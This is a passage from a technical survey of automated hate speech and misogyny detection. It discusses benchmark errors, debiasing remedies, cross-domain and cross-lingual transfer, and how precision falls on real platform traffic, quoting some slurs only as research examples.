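A fourth system from the original study, SiftNinja, classified about 80% of the counter-speech correctly, but it did so because it flagged hardly anything. It caught only 9% of the hateful sentences.

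In HateCheck's tests, BERT trained on Davidson's tweets also missed hate against women. It correctly classified 35% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69–74% when the same sentences were about other groups. This is consistent with the labeling by Davidson's crowd workers, who tended to mark sexist terms as offensive but not hateful.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only the absence of one weakness, so a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one. The sentences are short and were written for the tests, and the suite leaves out humour and misogynistic tropes. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten more languages and keeps the counter-speech tests, but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

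### Newer models

Over-reaction to identity words has largely disappeared from the most recent HateCheck results. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran the suite in September 2026 on four language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences was between 95% and 97%. (HateCheck has been public for years, so some of its sentences may have been in the models' training text.)

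GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This apparent bias partly reflects the choice of test sentences, since 8 of the 13 false alarms were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

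The bias is now reversed for women. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. One could defend either reading, but it is hard to justify using a different one for each group.

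Detectors handle counter-speech much better than they used to, but they still flag some of it by mistake. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, sometimes even though its explanation identified the phrase as a quotation. Detectors also make this mistake on real posts. Tonneau and colleagues examined harmless tweets that detectors had given high hate scores and found that many mentioned someone else's hate speech. In one, the user asked who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

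Reclaimed slurs are still hard for classifiers to judge. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems and Perspective on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay people, and "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Across the slurs, the systems agreed with the majority label at a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where the best system reached only 0.04.

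The comparison put the systems at a disadvantage. Annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a post alone often doesn't reveal, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. One of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots.

A sexism detector trained on EDOS may be following its training labels correctly when it flags a friendly use of "bitch". The EDOS definition of casual gendered slurs covers uses that don't attack women and makes no exception for friendly ones.

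LLMs can also label text as misogynistic when it doesn't mention women. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B missed 22 misogynistic texts but raised 581 false alarms, including one on a description of a fried dessert filled with fresh cheese. GPT-5.6 Terra's flags on religious advice in the Arabic comments were a subtler example of this.

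### False alarms on EDOS and HatEval

The ten best EDOS systems all wrongly flagged 62 of the 3,030 harmless test posts, or 2%. Kirk and colleagues reread 24 of these false alarms and found three common patterns.

Some of the wrongly flagged posts were counter-speech about how women suffer. One complained that women "aren't allowed to even be neutral" and have to entertain men to avoid being attacked. Others described the manosphere matter-of-factly. In one, a member explained that Men Going Their Own Way doesn't mean men who have stopped desiring women. It makes sense that a classifier would associate the names of such groups with sexism, since half of the EDOS posts come from manosphere forums.

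The posts in the third group each criticised one woman's actions. In the published example, the writer condemns an acquaintance for sleeping with a friend's boyfriend and ends with "Women can be dumb." Kirk and colleagues count this flag as an error by the systems, but the last sentence generalises about women, so other annotators could reasonably have called the post sexist.

False alarms made up 38% of the shared errors on EDOS, compared with the 89.1% reported for HatEval. Kirk and colleagues attribute this reversal to the subtler sexism in EDOS, but that may be only part of the reason. The HatEval figure covers every error made by three systems, while the EDOS figure covers only posts that all ten systems got wrong, so it leaves out false alarms that only some of them raised.

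The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on the share of harmless posts in a test. A classifier that got 10% of each class wrong on EDOS would miss 97 sexist posts and wrongly flag 303 harmless ones, so 76% of its errors would be false alarms. The shared errors include more misses than false alarms only because the systems jointly missed 10% of the sexist posts but flagged just 2% of the harmless ones. If those two rates held on a forum where 1% of posts are sexist, false alarms would outnumber misses by about 20 to 1.

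### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Dixon and colleagues balanced their data by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, so that texts containing an overrepresented identity term were toxic no more often than texts overall. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The false positive equality difference fell by 29%, but it didn't fall when they added the same number of random passages instead. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

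The same remedy has bigger drawbacks in misogyny detection, where words for women are very common. In the invented dataset above, 61% of posts containing "woman" are sexist. Lowering that share to 24% would take 3,040 extra harmless posts containing the word. Sexist posts would then make up only 18% of the whole dataset, and the classifier would become less likely to flag any post.

Nozza and colleagues saw that trade-off when they added tweets from Waseem and Hovy's collection to balance the terms. The false positive equality difference halved, from 17.49 to 8.80, but the classifier missed more of the misogynistic template sentences, and its AUC on the test tweets fell from 0.717 to 0.700. Adding random tweets from the same collection produced about three-fifths of the reduction in the equality difference, so balancing the terms accounted for less than half of it.

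**Swapped genders and other training data.** Park and colleagues tried three remedies on the sexist tweets. They replaced the network's word vectors with a published version from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes, added a copy of each tweet with the genders swapped, and trained the network on Founta's tweets before the sexist ones. The table shows the results for one of their networks.

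| Training | Gap in false alarms | Gap in misses | AUC, templates | AUC, ordinary tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| Swapped genders | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Both of these | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| Founta's tweets first | 0.181 | 0.241 | 0.761 | 0.874 |
| All three | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

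Park and colleagues highlight the fourth row, where the gaps fell by 89% and 98%. But the network's AUC on the templates was only 0.667, so it was still poor at telling abusive sentences from harmless ones and had become equally poor for both genders. With all three remedies, the gaps were slightly larger, but the network classified the template sentences much better. Its AUC on ordinary tweets fell by 0.033.

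Swapping genders also works poorly for detecting sexism. It turns "women can't drive" into "men can't drive" but keeps the label "sexist", which contradicts any definition that limits sexism to statements against women.

A developer can mask identity terms by replacing each one with a placeholder, so that the classifier can't use the term. "I am a woman" and "I am a plumber" then look alike, but so do "women are parasites" and "landlords are parasites", and only the first of those is sexist. Masking therefore suits a toxicity detector better than a sexism detector, which has to identify whom a post attacks. Even deleting harmless topic words lowered the score of Wiegand and colleagues' classifier.

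Developers can also change the training objective by adding a second penalty to the usual one for wrong labels, such as a penalty for a gap in false alarms between groups. In adversarial training, a second program tries to recover the author's or target's gender from the classifier's internal numbers, and the classifier is penalised when that program succeeds. Park and colleagues suggested this method but left it for future work. A heavier second penalty favours a smaller gap even if the classifier misses more toxic posts. A sexism detector that hid the target's gender would also have the same difficulty as one with masked words.

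With an LLM, a developer can state exceptions in the prompt. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which makes real abuse easier to miss.

Wang and Song gave their four models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Its excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 applied it literally.

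## Transfer to other communities, languages and periods

After training, a detector may have to work with a new definition, such as the one Wang and Song gave Hy4, or with another community, another language, or posts from a later year. Researchers often group these changes together. *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* notes that "cross-domain" commonly covers any move between datasets from two studies, even when both deal with the same kind of hate.

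### Four kinds of change

The same post can need a different label under a different definition. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Misogyny Detection in Twitter*, quote two tweets that each aim a crude sexual insult at a public figure. Under the AMI competition's rules, the tweet aimed at the commentator Tomi Lahren is misogynistic and the one aimed at Donald Trump is not, but a detector of offensive language should flag both. A classifier trained on AMI learns not to flag the Trump tweet, and more training on AMI labels will reinforce that.

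Another community may express the same kind of abuse in different words. Incels call women "foids", a word absent from most classifiers' training data. Familiar words can be a worse problem, because a classifier may have already learned a different meaning for them. The incel word list used to study Reddit in *The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes "toilet" as an insult for a woman, but a classifier trained on other people's posts has learned that the word is harmless.

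Posts in another language contain few of the words in a classifier's training data. Developers can translate the posts or use a multilingual encoder, which gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings in different languages. Translation is unreliable for slang. Pamungkas and colleagues found that Google Translate turned the English insult "hoe" into *azada*, the Spanish word for the garden tool, and left "skank" untranslated in its Italian output.

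Slang, targets and platform rules can change over time, so a classifier applied to later posts can have the same problems as one applied to a new community or a new definition.

Most experiments change several of these things together, which makes it hard to tell what caused a drop in score.

### Scores on other datasets

Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of nine English datasets and tested each classifier on all nine. They reduced every dataset's labels to "abusive" and "not abusive" and measured F1 on the abusive class. A classifier's F1 often fell by more than half when it was tested on a dataset other than its own.

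The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.74 on that dataset, while the one trained on about 144,000 Wikipedia comments, twelve times as many examples, scored 0.30. About 32% of the tweets are abusive, so flagging every tweet would score about 0.48. None of the eight classifiers trained on other datasets did noticeably better than that.

The same Wikipedia classifier scored 0.05 on a small set of newspaper comments, one of the worst results. A classifier trained on fewer than a thousand of the newspaper comments scored 0.82. Much of this gap probably comes from how abuse was defined. Karan and Šnajder counted a newspaper comment as abusive if even one annotator rated it above the lowest level of toxicity, which made 63% of the newspaper comments abusive, compared with 10% of the Wikipedia comments.

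Better models reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) repeated the cross-dataset test with BERT on four Twitter datasets in the same language. The table shows macro-F1, with training data in rows and test data in columns.

| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | Zampieri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
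| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Zampieri | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

A classifier trained on one dataset sometimes works well on another. BERT trained on the tweets of Zampieri and colleagues did almost as well on Founta's tweets as BERT trained on Founta's own. Transfer to or from Waseem and Hovy's dataset worked less well. By the time of the comparison, Twitter had removed nearly all of that dataset's racist tweets (17 of 1,972 were left), so it was in effect a dataset of sexism, while the other three cover offensive or hateful language of all kinds.

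The classifier trained on Zampieri's tweets labelled 57% of the sexist tweets "not offensive". Many of those labels may be right, since a sexist tweet can be polite. But the training data also contained very little sexism. Swamy and colleagues searched its 14,100 tweets for sexist terms from a hate speech lexicon and found only 55 matches.

One study of four datasets concluded that those with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better, because classifiers trained on Davidson's tweets, 77% of which are abusive, did well on the other datasets. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and classifiers trained on Zampieri's tweets, only 33% of which are abusive, did as well on Founta's dataset as those trained on Davidson's.

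Pamungkas and colleagues looked at misogyny in particular. The table gives F1 on the class being sought, again for BERT and English tweets.

| Trained on | Misogyny (AMI) | Sexism (Waseem and Hovy) | Offensive language (Zampieri) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (AMI) | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech against women (HatEval) | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Sexism (Waseem and Hovy) | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
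| Offensive language (Zampieri) | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Training a classifier on offensive language and testing it on misogyny worked far better than the reverse. That makes sense, because a detector of offensive language also catches many misogynistic insults (its recall was 0.75), whereas a classifier trained on misogyny learns to label insults to anyone else as harmless.

The classifier trained on sexism had a precision of 0.86 on the AMI tweets but a recall of only 0.20. Pamungkas and colleagues take this as evidence that misogyny is closer to hate speech against women than to sexism, in line with Kate Manne's distinction between the two. But the result could also come from differences in how the datasets were built, which the experiment can't separate from differences between the concepts. AMI and HatEval used the same methods of collection and labelling, and they overlapped so much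 that the researchers had to remove 489 AMI test tweets from the HatEval training data. By contrast, a few prolific authors wrote many of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets, which often concerned football commentators.

Fortuna and colleagues later compared 1,698 classifiers in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models* (2021). Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic" and "offensive" did better on other datasets than those trained on "hate speech". A classifier also had to do well on its own dataset to do well on others, though the tables above show that this isn't enough.

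### From general abuse to misogyny in Polish

*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, November 2026) examines the same question in Polish. The dataset contains 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. Of these, 377 are misogynistic, 44 contain gender stereotypes without open hostility, and 446 are neutral. Gajewska trained two encoders, a Polish BERT and HerBERT, on BAN-PL, a collection of posts that includes content removed by moderators of the Polish site Wykop. She then tested how well they separated neutral comments about Lewandowska from the rest.

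She also tested two ready-made safety classifiers, HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, without training them on either dataset. The table shows macro-F1.

| Model | General harmful language | Misogyny, no training on it | Misogyny, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |
| HerBERT-Guard | 0.749 | 0.686 | not tested |
| Bielik-Guard | 0.875 | 0.632 | not tested |

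BERT and HerBERT fell almost to the level of guessing. Going by the published scores, BERT missed nearly six in ten of the misogynistic and stereotyping comments, while HerBERT flagged about two-thirds of the neutral ones. Models trained on the same data can therefore turn out either too lenient or too strict, and a platform would need to label some local comments before it could correct for this.

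HerBERT-Guard's safety training data has an explicit category for hate, and Bielik-Guard's training data covers discrimination by gender. They may therefore have scored better only because their training data included more of the kind of content they had to detect. Gajewska similarly concludes that transfer depends on how broad and detailed the earlier training was.

The study is seriously limited because all its comments concern one woman and one controversy. The platform, topic and labelling method also changed along with the definition, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of moving from general abuse to misogyny.

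The reported split is also impossible. Gajewska lists 693 comments for training, 174 for validation and 174 for testing, a total of 1,041, but the dataset has only 867, which is 693 plus 174. The validation and test comments may therefore overlap. If they do, she chose the settings of the misogyny-trained models partly on test comments, which would inflate the scores in the last column. The middle column doesn't have this problem, because its models didn't use the Lewandowska comments for training or tuning. The true gap could be smaller than the reported one, between 0.568 and 0.753, but it is unlikely to disappear.

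#### Language models as annotators

Two LLMs, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, supplied most of the labels. An expert decided only the cases where their labels differed, so nobody corrected the mistakes both models made. Gajewska reports very high agreement between GPT-5.5 and the final labels, but this is partly a result of the labeling method, since GPT-5.5's label became final whenever Grok-4.3's matched it.

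A better check came from an expert who labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 79 of them (a kappa of 0.60) and Grok-4.3 on 73 (0.53). This agreement is about as high as that between human annotators in many of the datasets described earlier, but a perfect classifier would still lose points wherever the two models made the same error.

### India, Kenya and Nigeria

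Koch and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of community by using the same platform, guidelines and collection period for all three countries. In their main transfer test, they trained a classifier on data from two countries and tested it on data from the third.

The classifier, SetFit, fine-tunes a sentence encoder on pairs of comments, moving their vectors closer together if the labels match and further apart if they don't. It then fits a simple classifier to the vectors. A hundred labelled comments make 4,950 pairs, so even a small dataset provides many training examples. The table compares SetFit's macro-F1 with that of two OpenAI models given only the definitions.

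| Model and training | Does the comment refer to gender? | Is the reference negative, neutral or positive? |
|---|---|---|
| SetFit, all three countries | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| SetFit, the other two countries | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 nano, zero-shot | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Classifiers could still recognise comments about gender fairly well in a new country, because pronouns and words for women are a good clue almost anywhere. Their ability to judge the attitude behind a comment did not transfer as well. "Man must hustle", for example, can be a plain description, praise or a stereotype, depending on who reads it.

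The drop doesn't come from a shortage of data. SetFit trained within a single country had about 2,560 comments and scored within two points of the version trained on all three. The version trained on the other two countries had about 6,400 comments and did far worse.

Each country also had its own three annotators, so the classifier had to match new annotators' labelling habits as well as a new community's language. This matters most in Nigeria, where the annotators reached no majority on the attitude of 19% of the comments that refer to gender, compared with 1% in India. But the change of annotators can't fully explain the lower scores, because the score on the gender question fell furthest, to 0.69, when India was left out, and the Indian annotators agreed with each other most.

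An off-the-shelf toxicity classifier did much worse than any of these, with an F1 of 0.35 on negative comments, against 0.76 for SetFit. Both the communities and the definition used to label comments differed from those in its training data.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Pamungkas and colleagues trained seven systems on AMI tweets in English, Spanish or Italian and tested them on another of the three languages. Some systems translated the tweets, some used multilingual word vectors or multilingual BERT, and some did both. When trained and tested on the same language, BERT had scored 0.84 in English, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.85 in Italian.

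The table shows F1 on the misogynistic class. The last column is calculated from the share of misogynistic tweets in each test set, which was about half in Spanish and Italian and 39% in English.

| Trained on → tested on | Multilingual BERT | Best of the seven systems | Flagging every tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Italian → Spanish | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Spanish → Italian | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
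| English → Italian | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Spanish → English | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Italian → English | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

In four of the six language directions, even the best of seven systems, picked by its results on the test tweets, did not clearly beat a program that flags every tweet. From English to Italian, multilingual BERT labelled 31% of the tweets correctly, so reversing all its labels would have made 69% correct. Pamungkas and colleagues blame poor translation into Italian for the weak results of the systems that relied on it. That can't explain multilingual BERT's result, because it worked on the original tweets. Something in the English data must have predicted the opposite label in Italian, but it is unclear what.

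HurtLex is a lexicon of offensive words in many languages, sorted into categories such as words related to prostitution. In transfer from English to Spanish, adding the HurtLex categories found in each tweet to a system's input raised its recall from 0.65 to 0.87 and its F1 from 0.70 to 0.73. The lexicon probably recovered some of the slurs that translation had garbled.

These systems are old, and current multilingual models do far better, but they still perform better in English than in other languages. GPT-5 nano scored 0.87 at recognising references to gender in English YouTube comments, and between 0.72 and 0.76 for comments in local languages, mixed languages and languages that the researchers hadn't expected. On the attitude question, it fell from 0.62 in English to 0.36 in the unexpected languages, where SetFit, which used local labels, scored 0.61. Scores for English were also higher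 within each country, so the gap isn't just a difference between countries. Mixed-language comments are common, making up at least 30% of the comments in each country.

### What outsiders miss in incel forums

A community's language can be nearly as hard to understand as a foreign one. In *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum*, Yoder, Perry and colleagues (2023) studied 6.2 million comments from incels.is, a forum that opened in 2017 after Reddit banned r/incels. They first used a general list of 19,050 terms to count mentions of groups of people. Then they trained word vectors on the forum's comments, looked for words that appeared in contexts similar to those of the known terms, and checked the candidates by hand.

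This gave them 84 new terms, and they added common words ending in "-cel", such as "truecel" for a genuine incel. The mentions they found rose by 38%, from 6.46 million to 8.91 million. Nearly a quarter of the mentions of women used the forum's own derogatory words, such as "femoid". A classifier that doesn't recognize these words can't identify such a comment as being about women, let alone as insulting them.

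Yoder and colleagues counted words and did not test a classifier. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) gives some indirect evidence of how a general toxicity classifier performs. It compares r/Incels with r/ForeverAlone, where people also discuss loneliness but blame women for it much less. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a language model on each subreddit's posts, had both copies continue the same prompts, and scored the outputs with Detoxify, an open classifier similar to Perspective.

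Detoxify did not consistently rate either model as more toxic. It classified 12.0% of the r/Incels model's continuations as toxic, compared with 9.1% for the r/ForeverAlone model, but the average score for the most toxic continuation of each prompt was 32% for the r/Incels model and 77% for the r/ForeverAlone model. A lexicon of misogynistic language distinguished the two more clearly. At least one listed term appeared in 9.4% of the r/Incels model's continuations and 5.5% of the r/ForeverAlone model's, compared with 5.7% for the original model before fine-tuning.

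The lexicon's scores fell in the expected order, but that doesn't make it a good detector. It matches words regardless of context, so it would also flag people who quote or criticise incels. One of the largest gaps was in its list of terms for stoicism (1.7% against 0.2%), and these terms may be better evidence that a writer belongs to the subculture than that the text attacks women. Both instruments scored text written by a model, which may exaggerate or miss features of real posts.

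#### Two instruments that disagree

In a November 2026 study, Bertani and colleagues analyzed posts from across Reddit by 195 active members of r/incels, before and after each member's first contribution there. They measured toxicity with Perspective and hate speech with HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities.

After members joined, the average toxicity of their posts and the share labelled as hate speech both rose. In their comments (519,001, compared with 27,200 posts), average toxicity also rose, but the share labelled as hate speech fell. Both changes in the comments were statistically significant.

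The two results could both be right. Perspective responds to rudeness towards anyone, and a person can become ruder in everyday arguments while attacking groups less often. Alternatively, one classifier could be wrong. Members may have switched to in-group words that HateBERT misses, though its further training should have helped with those. HateBERT's labels also depend on how hate was defined in the examples used to fine-tune it, because its further training only taught it vocabulary.

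A researcher using only Perspective would report that the members' comments got worse after they joined the community, while one using only HateBERT would report that they improved. Human labels for a few hundred comments from each period would help resolve this disagreement. Any before-and-after study of this kind relies on its classifier working equally well in both periods, which is doubtful when joining a community changes how people write.

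### How fast classifiers age

Few studies have directly measured how quickly a misogyny classifier loses accuracy, and the indirect evidence doesn't give a rate. On incels.is, mentions of women stayed level or fell slightly between 2017 and 2021, while mentions of Jewish and LGBTQ+ people rose and mentions of Black people jumped in 2020. By 2021, a hate speech detector trained on the forum's first year would therefore have been applied to a different mix of targets. A detector for misogyny alone would have been less affected, unless the words for women also changed, which Yoder and colleagues didn't track.

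The Gab posts in EDOS date from 2016 to 2018, so a detector trained on them today gets no examples of slang or controversies from the past eight years on that platform. How much this reduces its accuracy is unknown, because much sexist language predates the internet.

To measure properly how a classifier ages, a team would have to collect posts from one community over several years and have the same annotators label them all in random order. Otherwise a falling score might come from a change in the annotators. The team would then train a classifier on the earliest year's posts and test it on those from each later year. If they also trained a new classifier for each year, they could tell whether the old one had aged or the posts had become harder to classify.

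Scoring services and test sets also change over time. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* cites a finding that newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores to the same prompts. A researcher comparing scores from different years could mistake an update to the service for an improvement in behaviour. After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rescore the old texts with it. When researchers can share only tweet identifiers, the test set shrinks as tweets disappear. By 2019, only 11,112 of Waseem and Hovy's 16,914 tweets were still available, so a score from that year isn't strictly comparable with one from 2016.

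### Which remedies help

Further training on unlabelled community text, as in HateBERT, addresses the problem of unfamiliar words. But the model can't learn from it which posts a new definition covers. On EDOS, further training on unlabelled posts left DeBERTa's score on the yes-or-no task unchanged, even though those posts came from the same platforms as the test data. The disagreement over the r/incels comments is another reason not to assume that a model trained on a community's language will classify it correctly.

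**A few local labels** are the remedy with the best evidence. They helped in every comparison above, including the Polish one, whose split is doubtful. A model trained on them learns the local words and the local definition together, which none of the other remedies achieves. The labelling takes modest effort by the standards of the field. Koch and colleagues had three people label 3,200 comments per country, and Karan and Šnajder got a better result from under a thousand newspaper comments than from any larger dataset. However, someone has to repeat the work in each new place.

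**Mixing datasets** is less reliable. Pooling datasets with different definitions gives the model contradictory labels. When Pamungkas and colleagues added a second set of AMI tweets to BERT's training data, its F1 on the first set rose from 0.84 to 0.85, but adding offensive tweets lowered it to 0.78. Adding hate speech against women to the training data for offensive language lowered F1 on offensive tweets from 0.69 to 0.48, probably because the added data labels insults to other people as harmless.

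To reduce the contradiction between datasets, Karan and Šnajder used a classifier that gives every word three weights: one shared by both datasets, one for the original dataset and one for the added dataset. A general insult such as "moron" can then count as abusive in both, while "feminazi" counts mainly in the dataset about sexism. Adding a dataset on aggression this way raised F1 on a small set of sexist and racist tweets from 0.68 to 0.73. Performance improved significantly on six of the nine datasets with at least one added dataset, though four of those six were Wikipedia sets with overlapping comments. Performance on the newspaper comments fell whichever dataset was added.

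Prompting an LLM is the easiest way to handle a new definition, because a developer can rewrite the prompt without retraining anything. In the GENDIS results, it also worked best for a country with no labelled comments. GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 on the attitude question without any examples, compared with 0.47 for a classifier trained on the neighbouring datasets. Where local labels existed, SetFit did slightly better than GPT-5.4 at a small fraction of the cost. SetFit's lead on the attitude question was wider on the randomly drawn comments alone, where it scored 0.64 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.53.

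Performance depends heavily on the choice of LLM. In three-class classification of the Polish comments, the Polish models PLLuM and Bielik had macro-F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.36 when given a definition, while a fine-tuned HerBERT-Guard reached 0.74. Part of HerBERT-Guard's lead comes from the stereotyping class, which had only about nine test comments, but the two LLMs were also much less accurate overall (52% and 43%, against 78%).

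A team moving a detector to a new community needs local labels, even if it plans to use a prompted LLM, because it has no other way to find out whether the detector still works. With two hundred labelled posts, the team could estimate accuracy only to within about seven percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank two good systems, but precise enough to detect a drop like the one in Polish, where BERT's accuracy fell from 88% to 58%.

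## Performance on ordinary platform traffic

Precision depends on how rare abuse is as well as on how good the classifier is. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would perform on a million posts at four levels of prevalence. These levels come, in order, from EDOS, the Nigerian and Indian YouTube comments, and the random tweets of Tonneau and colleagues.

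| Prevalence | Abusive posts | Caught | Missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 240,000 | 192,000 | 48,000 | 38,000 | 83% |
| 9.2% | 92,000 | 73,600 | 18,400 | 45,400 | 62% |
| 2.5% | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 48,750 | 29% |
| 0.7% | 7,000 | 5,600 | 1,400 | 49,650 | 10% |

As abuse gets rarer, the classifier has less of it to catch, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. The relation is simple when written as odds:

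odds that a flagged post is abusive = (recall / false alarm rate) × odds that any post is abusive

With a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the classifier is 16 times as likely to flag an abusive post as a harmless one. But when only 0.7% of posts are abusive, harmless posts outnumber them 142 to 1, so only about one in ten flagged posts is abusive. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the classifier could flag only 0.56% of harmless posts, a ninth of the original rate.

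This calculation assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same, which it may not. Many of the harmless posts in EDOS come from the same forums and keyword searches as the sexist ones, so they are probably easier to mistake for sexism than posts about football or the weather. Researchers have to test a classifier on a random sample of ordinary traffic to find out how well it performs there.

### HateDay

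Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay from 240,000 tweets sampled at random from a single day, September 21, 2022. The sample has 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The hateful label included hate against political groups, which made up 66% of the hate in German.

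The HateDay study then tested classifiers that were publicly available in August 2024: the most downloaded open models for each language or country, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. Average precision was 9.4% on the HateDay dataset, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences.

Part of this gap comes from the measure. A random ordering would score about 0.7% on HateDay but more than 50% on HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful. The 9.4% is also an average over weak and strong models. Going by the published scores, the best model for each language or country averaged about 20%, and the two LLMs averaged less than 5%. But 20% is still poor, and even the best models never had both precision and recall above 50%.

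The scores also varied widely. Perspective's average precision was 42.9% on Indian tweets and 37.7% on French tweets, but only 10.1% on English tweets, even though English has far more training data than most languages.

#### Why the scores were low

The main problem was offensive tweets that attacked no group, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." They made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In five of the 12 samples, including English, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

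Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, so even a fairly good classifier could give high scores to more offensive tweets than hateful ones. Suppose offensive tweets are 19 times as common, and a classifier gives high scores to 60% of hateful tweets and 10% of offensive ones. About three offensive tweets would then get a high score for every hateful one.

Tonneau and colleagues also examined the misses, defined as hateful tweets outside the top 1% of scores. Political hate was overrepresented among them in 10 of the 12 samples and gender-based hate in 7. Seven of 12 is weak evidence that classifiers miss gender-based hate more often than other kinds, since 12 coin tosses would give seven or more heads 39% of the time. The misses also included more tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

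Tonneau and colleagues attribute poor detection to a mismatch between the groups that academic datasets cover and the groups attacked on Twitter. Detection was better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the number of labelled examples made no significant difference. With only 12 samples, other explanations are possible. For example, India had both a good match and the highest prevalence, and high prevalence raises average precision by itself.

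HateDay has few hateful tweets to test on, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, so the scores for individual countries are uncertain. It also covers only text from one platform on one day. The LLMs were small even for 2024, and the researchers tried only one prompt. Platforms have private models and can use information that public models lack, such as a user's history and reports from other users.

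### A larger sample and a stronger model

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and added GPT-5.1. This time the annotators followed Twitter's own policy, which did not list political groups as protected. That is probably the main reason only 0.29% of tweets counted as hateful.

Without labelled examples, GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging far more harmless ones, so its precision was very low. The best supervised classifiers had the same trade-off at every threshold. GPT-5.1 gave each tweet a label without a score, so the researchers couldn't make it stricter by raising a threshold.

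This is fairly good evidence that a stronger model alone doesn't remove the problem. However, GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, labelled examples might have helped it, and the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.50).

The supervised classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at labelling them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 2,900 of a million tweets were hateful, the 32,000 with the highest scores would include about 1,450 of them. Deleting all 32,000 would be indefensible, because about 21 out of 22 would not be hateful. But a moderator who read them would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as one who read tweets at random.

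### Perspective and its closure

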